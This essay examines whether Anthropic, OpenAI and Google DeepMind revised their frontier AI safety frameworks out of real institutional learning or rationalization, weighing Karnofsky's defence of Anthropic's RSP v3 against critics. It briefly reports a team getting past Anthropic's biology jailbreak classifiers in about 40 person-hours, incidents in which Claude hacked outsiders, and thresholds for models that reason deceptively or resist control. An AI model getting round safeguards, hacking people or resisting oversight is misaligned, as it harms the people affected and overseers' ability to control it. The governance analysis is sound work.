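# Institutional learning or rationalization? Testing AI developers' accounts of their first safety frameworks

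## What the companies promised, what they changed and what they say they learned

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and what it will do as those abilities appear. Most frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and leave ordinary faults like wrong answers to other policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Twelve companies had published a framework by the time of METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

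Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three began as voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require the largest developers to publish similar frameworks. California's law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though each developer sets its own thresholds.

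All three companies wrote their own safety frameworks, so they were free to revise them. Each has done so and has said that the revisions reflect what it learned. Some readers take these accounts as honest reports of experience, while others think the companies no longer wanted to keep certain promises and looked for reasons to drop them.

### How an if-then commitment works

In 2023 language models were essentially chat interfaces, and the companies were worried about dangers from models that nobody had built yet. Anthropic (2026) describes its response as the if-then commitment, a promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. The stated level of capability is called a capability threshold. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set and ASL-3 was stricter. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above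 largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Biological weapons are the best example because Anthropic both tested for the risk and put safeguards in place. Its threshold, CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Nobody can test for that directly, so the company used indirect tests. According to METR, it ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, measured how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open biology benchmark.

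Anthropic then had to judge such results by a rule it had set for itself. According to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it had to show that a dangerous ability was absent or, failing that, act as though it were present. The rule mattered because the results were unclear. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests alone could not support a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this state the "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but the level of risk remained unclear, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

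Because the rule required safeguards in cases of doubt, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Some of these were classifiers, separate models that screen what users type and what the main model writes, and block material that could help with a weapon. The others were security measures to keep criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic says it did all this at reasonable cost.

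According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment was unilateral, meaning it held whatever competitors did. The biology case never tested it, because the safeguards were feasible and the company could afford them.

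The other two frameworks have the same basic shape. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could open up new routes, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. Google DeepMind's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that when a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before any external launch. All three companies also set conditions for halting both deployment and development, which METR did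 not find in every framework it surveyed.

### Fifteen versions in three years

The three companies have published fifteen versions of their safety frameworks, nine by Anthropic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep dated lists on their websites, and Anthropic also logs its changes, usually with a reason, at the back of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some revisions loosen a framework by allowing something the earlier text forbade or by dropping a duty. Others tighten it by forbidding something the earlier text allowed or by adding a duty. Many revisions do both, and some of the smaller ones mostly clarify wording.

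| Company | Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | General requirements in place of many fixed tests and lists of safeguards; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
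| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, separating the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside review of risk assessments |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
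| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; new rules on who sees unredacted risk assessments |
| OpenAI | First version | December 2023 | First version |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Two thresholds, High and Critical; persuasion moved to other policies |
| OpenAI | Rewrite | Reported 18 August 2026 | No published text found by early December 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
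| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Included exploratory warning levels for deceptive reasoning by models |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation; wider treatment of models that resist control |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked Capability Levels, to catch less extreme risks sooner |

Anthropic updated its policy page again on 2 December 2026, but the page still lists version 3.4 as the latest version of the policy.

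OpenAI's position is less settled. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework after a model named Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold, and it still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. On 18 November, it described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for the 2025 framework since then, though it may have done so quietly.

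### What the companies say they learned

A retrospective is a developer's own account of what it learned from running its safety framework and why it revised the framework. Anthropic has written three, all unsigned. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published announcements that serve roughly the same purpose.

Anthropic published the earliest and longest of these accounts in May 2024, five months before it first revised its framework. It runs to about 3,000 words and goes team by team. Many of its lessons seem to come from having tried the work. Question-and-answer tests are quick to run but may reflect real danger poorly. Trials with human subjects give better evidence but take a long time. Testers can never be sure they have drawn out everything a model can do, and at some point trying very hard to draw out a dangerous skill becomes indistinguishable from training the model to have it.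 About 8% of staff were working on security or closely related areas. The account could support either reading of the later revisions, as learning or as rationalization. Anthropic wrote that "overly-specific requirements" were unlikely to last, which anticipates the looser wording of version 2.0, but it also defended setting test thresholds in advance, even if they were crude, because clear commitments help a company resist production pressures to relax its standards.

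The second account came with version 2.0 in October 2024, under the heading "Learning from Experience". It is only about 450 words long, and most of it is confession. Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its own policy:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
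- Some of its evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as having it reason step by step.
- In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned, because nobody knew how to predict such a margin with confidence.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and it was the only judge of how serious they were. It drew the lesson that the policy needed more flexibility, which would reduce the demands on the company. It also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance, which would add to them.

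The third account, about 2,300 words long, accompanied version 3.0 in February 2026. In it Anthropic assessed its hopes from 2023. It had hoped that the policy would force it to build safeguards and that rivals would adopt similar policies, and it counts both as successes. It notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" (OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight). The failures involved persuading other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would convince them of the danger, but the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it anticipated, and uncertain results make a weak case for collective action. Governments also moved slowly, and political priorities shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

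Anthropic also said that the safeguards for the highest levels might prove impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which has described its own top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes safety goals, which it grades in public but does not treat as hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report, its assessment of the risk from its models, every three to six months.

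The three parts of this argument draw on experience in different ways. Anthropic could have discovered the ambiguity of the thresholds only by running tests and trying to interpret them. Its view of Washington came from watching politics. Anthropic says in the same post that it recognised from the start that meeting the highest levels alone would be difficult, and that it had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it mattered. It later learned that this help had not come, at least not yet.

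OpenAI's post of April 2025 is about 900 words long and unsigned. "We've learned a great deal from our own testing," OpenAI wrote, also crediting outside experts and "lessons from the field". The post then lists the changes: five criteria for deciding which risks to track, the two thresholds, new reports on safeguards, and a provision that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The closest it comes to a lesson is its remark that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so the company needed automated tests that could keep pace. That explains why it changed its testing. For most of the other items, OpenAI explains what the new rule is for but not what, if anything, went wrong with the old one. It mentions no missed deadlines or misleading tests.

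Google DeepMind's post is shorter still, at roughly 800 words including the April 2026 addition, and it is the only one of the five with named authors. Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had "incorporated lessons learned from implementing previous versions" but did not specify any. They did trace one change, the new threshold for harmful manipulation, to the company's research into how AI systems manipulate people. This is a kind of learning, but it comes from studying models and is little evidence of how the framework itself had worked.

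Most of the material for judging the companies' honesty therefore comes from Anthropic, which has said the most. Its accounts describe mistakes and failed expectations, and they make an argument that critics can challenge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given critics much less to examine, but that is not evidence that they learned less or had better reasons for their changes.

Candour does not settle the matter for Anthropic either. Institutional learning here means changing a policy because of evidence, when different evidence would have led to a different decision. Rationalization means finding reasons for a conclusion one already favours on other grounds, and it need not be conscious or dishonest. Anthropic missed an evaluation deadline by three days and afterwards extended the interval from three months to six, on the ground that rushed testing is worse testing. An engineer who had sat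 through a rushed evaluation might give that reason. A manager who wanted fewer interruptions to the release schedule might sincerely give it too, having come to notice the faults of frequent testing more than its benefits. They could even be the same person. Telling learning from rationalization therefore requires more than the stated reason, even when it is sincere.

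## The case that the companies learned from experience

The fullest argument that a company learned from running its safety framework is Holden Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. The next month he began pushing for the changes that became version 3.0, and he led the work on it. He published the essay the day the new policy came out and says the views in it are his own. The other two companies have said so little that the case for learning is mostly about Anthropic.

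Karnofsky does not regret version 3.0, though he writes that many people accept it as a sad necessity. He thinks the old policy had design flaws, that the company found them by trying to follow it, and that the new policy will do more to reduce risk.

### The goals of the policy

In 2023 Karnofsky had three goals for policies like Anthropic's. The first was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that has publicly called a kind of model unsafe without certain protections will look bad if it builds the model without them, so it should try hard to have them in time. The second was to get companies to try out practices that governments could later require. Third, he hoped that testing models against stated thresholds would bring people closer to agreement about the risks. None of these goals depended on an unbreakable promise, and he says a voluntary pause in AI development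 was never a core goal.

Anthropic lists much the same hopes, which it calls its "theory of change". One of its disappointments was that the policy did little to create agreement about risk.

Karnofsky is somewhat more positive on that last point. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed they were good enough. He worked on the report and found that writing it exposed the weakest parts of the company's defences. Since then, when someone proposes loosening a safeguard, colleagues often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. His verdict on regulation is mixed. Laws now require companies to have frameworks, but he does not think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

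### Three attempts to meet a standard

Karnofsky's main evidence is what happened when Anthropic tried to meet its standards. The clearest success was in defending against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The ASL-3 standard required strong defences against jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon. The policy was largely why Anthropic's researchers prioritised the classifiers that block weapons-related material.

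Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into the systems that serve Claude to customers and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies offering Claude ran the same protections. These people had different managers and plenty of other work. The policy gave them a common goal that the leadership had publicly endorsed, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer followed the decisions that affected it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very much like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

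The strength of the protection is still debatable. In the comments under the essay, one reader estimated that about ten hours of work would get a dangerous answer out of any model. His example involved a chemical weapon, and Anthropic's claim at the time excluded chemical weapons. But a member of the team behind that example wrote that they had later got past the biology safeguards too, in roughly 40 person-hours. They reported the flaw and it was fixed. Anthropic's safeguards were a real obstacle, but perhaps not enough to stop a patient and skilled group.

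Karnofsky considers security a mixed case. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to build up its security staff and systems and to limit how quickly data could leave its network, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would protect the company against a wider range of attacks.

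Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded such employees, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met this easier standard even without the new limits. Anthropic adopted the easier reading in version 2.2, in the same month that it activated the safeguards.

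Anthropic's planning failed at ASL-4. People at the company generally understood the higher standards to mean protecting model weights from hackers working for governments. Anthropic would need this protection once a model could substantially help a state weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI progress, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would do so within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could be ready in time only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

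The urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Teams could try long shots that would probably waste their time, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Everyone knew that declaring a threshold crossed would force the company to slow down or stop. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. When a commenter took the passage as evidence that the company could not govern itself, Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives.

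This testimony is important because outsiders could hardly have discovered it themselves. A statement Anthropic made two weeks before version 3.0 supports part of it. The company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its lower threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully do the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Pressure can do most harm where judgements are subjective. But crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed argument about the model's risks, not to adopt ASL-4 security. The statement therefore confirms that the judgements were difficult, but it does not show that anyone felt pressured.

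### Why rigid promises can backfire

Karnofsky concludes from these cases that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if whoever wrote it foresaw the future well enough to choose the right commitment, but can otherwise get in the way of doing the right thing. Safety staff may spend their time on compliance instead of more important work. People who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. A very expensive safety measure that achieves little can turn people against safety measures in general. Karnofsky therefore wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He says he does not value business goals for their own sake, but thinks weighing them reduces risk in the end.

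The old policy started from the safeguards expected to make the risk low, rather than from what a company could do. Karnofsky now prefers goals that are ambitious, achievable and very likely to be useful. By analogy, he says, a runner will go faster trying to beat their own five-kilometre record than trying to beat the world record.

The list of past changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes smaller examples of bad guesses, which are unsurprising in a new field. In 2023 the company had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards, partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more. A year later it concluded that the ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for ASL-3. It had also specified its tests in advance, but then found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the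 board to approve each one beforehand.

If first guesses are usually poor, companies must be able to correct them. Karnofsky always saw the 2023 policy as a first version, and Anthropic has long called it a living document. He objects to the idea that any loosening is dishonourable, and writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if he had expected people to think that way. He wants each change judged on its merits, but accepts that change should take some effort, though a little less than the year he spent on this one. GovAI also welcomes Anthropic's continued revisions because it doubts that current frameworks will suit more capable models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still defending the changes in October 2026 as necessary for flexibility.

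The point about first drafts is a good one, because if critics punish every retreat equally, a careful company will promise very little. But Karnofsky goes further and argues that a strict promise to pause does little good in any company. It distorts planning where people care about safety, he argues, and other companies will drop it as soon as it becomes burdensome. This argument leaves out companies whose staff care about safety but also face strong commercial pressure. Anthropic described itself in roughly those terms in May 2024, when it defended clear commitments as a way to resist such pressure.

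Another possible explanation for the success with jailbreaks is that staff worked so hard on them because Anthropic might otherwise have had to hold back its models. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from having a public goal that the leadership supported, and Version 3.0 relies on that kind of pressure. The penalty for missing the safety goals in its published Frontier Safety Roadmap is embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. He is fairly optimistic that this will be enough, but he calls it an open question, and people inside the company have debated it. One success and one failure cannot show which explanation is right, because the successful goal was both easier to reach and backed by the threat of holding back models.

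### Why a pause might not raise the alarm

Part of the original appeal of a pause was that if a leading company stopped because its models had become dangerous, governments and rivals might take the danger seriously. Karnofsky thinks this plan assumed a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for the company to prevent harm but late enough to convince the world of the danger.

That assumption fails in the zone of ambiguity. Nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. A company that paused in that situation would have to justify the pause without persuasive evidence. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate it would look deluded, while its rivals would speed up and find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that the leader in a race is better placed to propose a truce than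 someone who has dropped out.

He has a private document describing circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause, even if it does so alone. But those circumstances depend on things like the political mood and who would find the evidence convincing, and he has little confidence that anyone could turn them into a precise rule.

This is a forecast of how people would react to a pause, which no leading company has tried. GovAI, which is broadly sympathetic to version 3.0, expects a different reaction. It thinks a pause would have been a credible sign of serious risk and could have prompted others to act, and that a published report admitting to unacceptable risk will not have the same effect. The zone of ambiguity is a strong reason to doubt that a pause would persuade people by itself, but a weaker reason to think it would achieve nothing, because a company's willingness to give up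 a great deal of money is also some evidence of the risk.

Anthropic could have waited until it reached the higher thresholds to change its policy, but Karnofsky wishes it had made the change much sooner than it did. He says that the old rules were distorting the company's work every day, and that the new reports and roadmaps needed time to improve and spread to other companies. He also thought that breaking a promise at the last moment would set a worse example than openly revising it in advance, and that the last moment might not be far away. By changing the policy early, Anthropic avoided the charge that it had rewritten its rules to release one particular model, though it also removed an obstacle its leaders could already see coming.

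### What counts in the account's favour

Karnofsky admits much that a company would normally prefer to leave out. He says Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause. He takes part of the blame for the emphasis on protecting weights. He concedes that version 3.0 should ideally require outside review at a lower level of capability but does not, partly because the team ran short of time. He writes that society cannot leave AI safety to the companies.

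Some of these admissions are better evidence than others. His testimony about pressure embarrasses Anthropic, but it is only partly against his interest, because it is also his best argument for removing the promise that caused the pressure. One commenter pointed out that he also has a financial interest through his marriage. His praise for what the old policy achieved is stronger evidence, because it makes it harder to argue for replacing that policy.

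Anthropic's refusal to define ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy is also some evidence that it learned from experience, because many people would not have noticed if it had. Its options were limited, since Anthropic had already said in version 2.2 that ASL-4 security would protect against thieves working for states. Still, a company that wanted only to escape an obligation could have done so more quietly, and Anthropic chose a way that was bound to attract criticism.

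Karnofsky and Anthropic do not quite agree about what the company learned. The announcement emphasizes slow governments and a political climate hostile to regulation, and version 3.0 attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. Karnofsky says that the bad political news was already old and that design flaws were the main reason for the change. He attributes the difference to people having understood the policy differently from the start, and believes that both accounts are honest. People who had agreed on a cover story would probably have told it more consistently. But the difference matters for the case for learning, because anyone could observe the politics from outside, while the evidence for the design flaws is largely Karnofsky's account of what he saw.

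### Could Anthropic have used its escape clause?

Karnofsky's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that Anthropic could not meet these goals alone to the conclusion that it should drop its unilateral commitment. Even the first claim is uncertain, because Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, and RAND's "currently not possible" refers to a higher level of security than the one GovAI equates with ASL-4. As late as May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". By then Karnofsky had been arguing for a new policy for three months, and he says he already doubted in 2023 that a company could keep out state hackers if powerful AI came very soon.

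Even if he is right that the goals were out of reach, Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and saved the old policy's exception for when it was needed. The promise had never been strictly unconditional. In 2023, a footnote allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in 2024, as GovAI explains. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

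Karnofsky says that this would not obviously have been wrong. His first objection is that staff would have had two incompatible plans, one with goals they could reach and one with goals they could not, and the company would have had to tell them to follow the achievable one. That is a real problem for deciding what people should work on, but it has less bearing on what the company should release. Anthropic could have told its security team to pursue the achievable goals while still promising to hold back a model that it could not make safe.

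He also doubts that using the escape clause would have alarmed anyone. He fears that other companies would have learned that they could scrap a safety promise whenever it became inconvenient, and that nobody would mind. But some may draw the same conclusion from version 3.0, as GovAI worries. GovAI's own objection to the escape clause is that it would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the total risk. That temptation remains in version 3.0, though the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve any Risk Report that relies partly on such an argument.

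The exception was not available in February 2026 anyway. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while less careful developers continued, "has not yet arisen". It could either change the policy then or wait. The case against waiting depends mainly on Karnofsky's claim that the threat of a pause was already distorting the company's judgement.

If it was, Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and given the judgement to someone else. Karnofsky says he was reluctant to require outside review immediately because reviewers would see secret material and could criticise the company unfairly in ways it could not answer in public, and because Anthropic's staff have social and financial ties to many of the organisations that might do the work. These are good reasons to start carefully, but they do not show that removing the consequence was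 better than working towards independent judges, which Anthropic says it wants anyway.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to hold back development and deployment if it has a clear lead in building an extremely capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its main competitors can make such an argument and it cannot. The important change is in what happens when Anthropic lacks evidence about its rivals. Without that evidence, it previously could not lower its safeguards, whereas now it does not have to delay. Karnofsky himself says that such evidence is very hard to get.

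GovAI considered all three options (pausing, using the escape clause and dropping the promise) and preferred the last, mainly because it thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. That is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, which GovAI already thought likely. Dropping the promise is a much larger loss to someone who believes there was a fair chance Anthropic would have kept it.

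## The case that the lessons are excuses, or that they do not support the changes

Critics of the revisions make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the lessons did not cause the changes, because the companies wanted to drop burdensome promises and went looking for reasons. The second is that a lesson is true but the company drew the wrong conclusion from it, like a driver who learns that his speedometer is unreliable and decides he can ignore the speed limit.

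The charge that the lessons are excuses concerns a company's motives. But a company could be entirely sincere and still draw lessons that do not support the changes it made.

### Judges in their own case

According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 revision, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he picks makes the final decision on releases and can do so without the internal safety advisers, but the board can overrule that decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), concluded that OpenAI's leadership could do what it wanted and revise the framework if the framework got in the way.

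Both companies also run most of their own tests and write their own accounts of what they learned. That is normal for a voluntary policy, but it means a company can act on a lesson without anyone outside agreeing that it is real.

The commercial stakes are large. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and one commenter under Karnofsky's essay was astonished that people could discuss the change at such length without mentioning that Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire. Another commenter pointed out that people at Anthropic have pledged to give away most of their wealth, which might greatly increase spending on AI safety. But that commenter recognised that people who plan to give their money away still have a reason to want the company to do well, which could bias their judgement too.

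Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with TIME. He said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He may be right, but a company that just wanted to keep training models would also say this.

### Nine complaints and an answer

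Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, put the change in a wider pattern in October 2026. Mowshowitz lists his nine complaints about Anthropic, together with Amodei's reply. Four were about the company's growth:

- It had its own team designing chips.
- It had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.
- Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks.
- It was spending huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research.

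Two were about Anthropic's safety policies. Version 3.0 had dropped the unilateral commitments, and Anthropic had been the first company to write a weaker framework to supplement its main one. Calvin said the supplementary framework had no binding rules for models used only inside the company.

The last three were about politics. Anthropic had written to Congress that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and later walked this back. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also shared a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

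Amodei called the first four ordinary business and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He defended both policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer, including supporting California's AI safety law, filtering biological material very strictly, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs of these decisions were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

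The list is good evidence against the crude view that Anthropic always puts money first. It is much weaker evidence about version 3.0, because a company that makes sacrifices in one area can still make excuses in another. Calvin was also objecting to the company's flexibility, so he needed to hear why it should have more.

Amodei wrote that a company has far more influence on the industry's safety practices when it is at the frontier, and called this "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". The lesson may well be true, but any company would welcome it. If market success makes a company useful for safety, almost anything that helps it compete can count as a safety measure.

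### What Anthropic's staff had told people

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, offers more direct evidence. In his replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. He also quotes a 2023 exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy.

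Hubinger now says he meant only that the text stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change it. Habryka finds this absurd. He imagines a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then a week later uses a clause about updating its privacy policy to justify sharing them all.

If Habryka's account is right, the suspicion of rationalization is more serious, because staff described the policy as firm when they wanted to reassure critics, and the company treated it as provisional once firmness became a burden. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), saw this as a repetition. Many people had earlier understood from Anthropic that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did, they heard that nobody had strictly promised otherwise. He also quotes the AI risk writer Rob Bensinger, who had come to think he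 should have expected people at AI companies to rationalize breaking promises.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He said that he and many colleagues had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. But he denied that the company had at some point secretly decided that its firm promises were conditional. He said that the early versions never made clear what a "commitment" was, and that staff could follow discussions of a new approach from January 2025.

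Karnofsky's own record is better. Habryka calls him clear and consistent over time. In an earlier paper on if-then commitments, Karnofsky wrote that companies would delay development "if needed", but he also suggested that they include escape clauses in case a less careful rival was about to overtake them. He accepts that the complaints about other staff probably have some truth to them, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it.

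Anthropic clearly let people believe it had made a firmer promise than the one it kept, but that does not show that its reasons for dropping the promise were false. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wants people to hold the company accountable, because otherwise its promises are worth little.

Some long-standing sceptics felt vindicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, asked people to notice how often his cynicism about such promises had proved right. But cynics would expect a company to drop an unworkable promise, and so would optimists who think companies learn from their mistakes.

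### What the texts can show

In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. The first framework had defined the Critical level for persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The new framework covers only severe harms that meet several conditions, including being instantaneous or irremediable. Mowshowitz thinks that a very persuasive AI could do harm that people never undo, because it would have persuaded them not to. He also warns that OpenAI's list of changes is incomplete, and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler identified an omission.

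*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical essay, however, endorses the removal of persuasion, though with some worry about manipulation. It also welcomes the removal of "unknown unknowns", a category for dangers nobody had identified yet, which Mowshowitz wanted to keep. Both critics distrust OpenAI's leadership, but they disagree about which deletions made the framework worse.

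SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have got 51%.

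They found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They wrote that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless a company publishes a log of its changes with reasons. Anthropic publishes such a log, so this complaint applies less to it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in SaferAI's first round, in October 2024, but that round counted everything the companies had published, while the later one counted only their frameworks.

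SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic is for version 2.2 of its framework. SaferAI does not seem to have scored version 3.0, and a lower score would be weak evidence about why the company made the changes. SaferAI gives fewer points for "we may" than for "we will", whereas Karnofsky argues that a firm promise can be worse than a flexible one. Its method also assumes that companies will keep their promises, so a company can score well by promising things it will not do.

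The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published after the change, again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. The index covers much more than safety frameworks, and a company can get worse and still get the highest grade.

Critics have therefore shown that the companies had both motive and opportunity to rationalize, but not that they did so. To show that, critics would need some reason to think that Anthropic would have dropped its promise even if its tests had given clear answers and governments had been eager to help. The text of a policy does not provide such a reason. Neither does the company's benefit from the change, since a change can save a company money and also be right, and the people burdened by a bad rule may even be the first to notice that it is bad.

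### The same lesson can support opposite rules

The other criticism is that the lessons do not support the changes, whatever the motives behind them. Karnofsky had argued that the evidence of risk was too ambiguous for a pause to persuade the world. A commenter called aysja replied that this ambiguity was a reason for much more caution, because no company can know what is safe to build if nobody can measure the risk. The commenter added that models were more powerful than in 2023, the hope of measuring their dangers had faded and the politics had got worse, and that Anthropic had responded by giving up its red lines.

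Karnofsky replied that stricter commitments are not necessarily less reckless. He wrote that they would be if pausing were clearly the best way to reduce risk, but he does not think it is. He also thinks the technical situation has improved somewhat.

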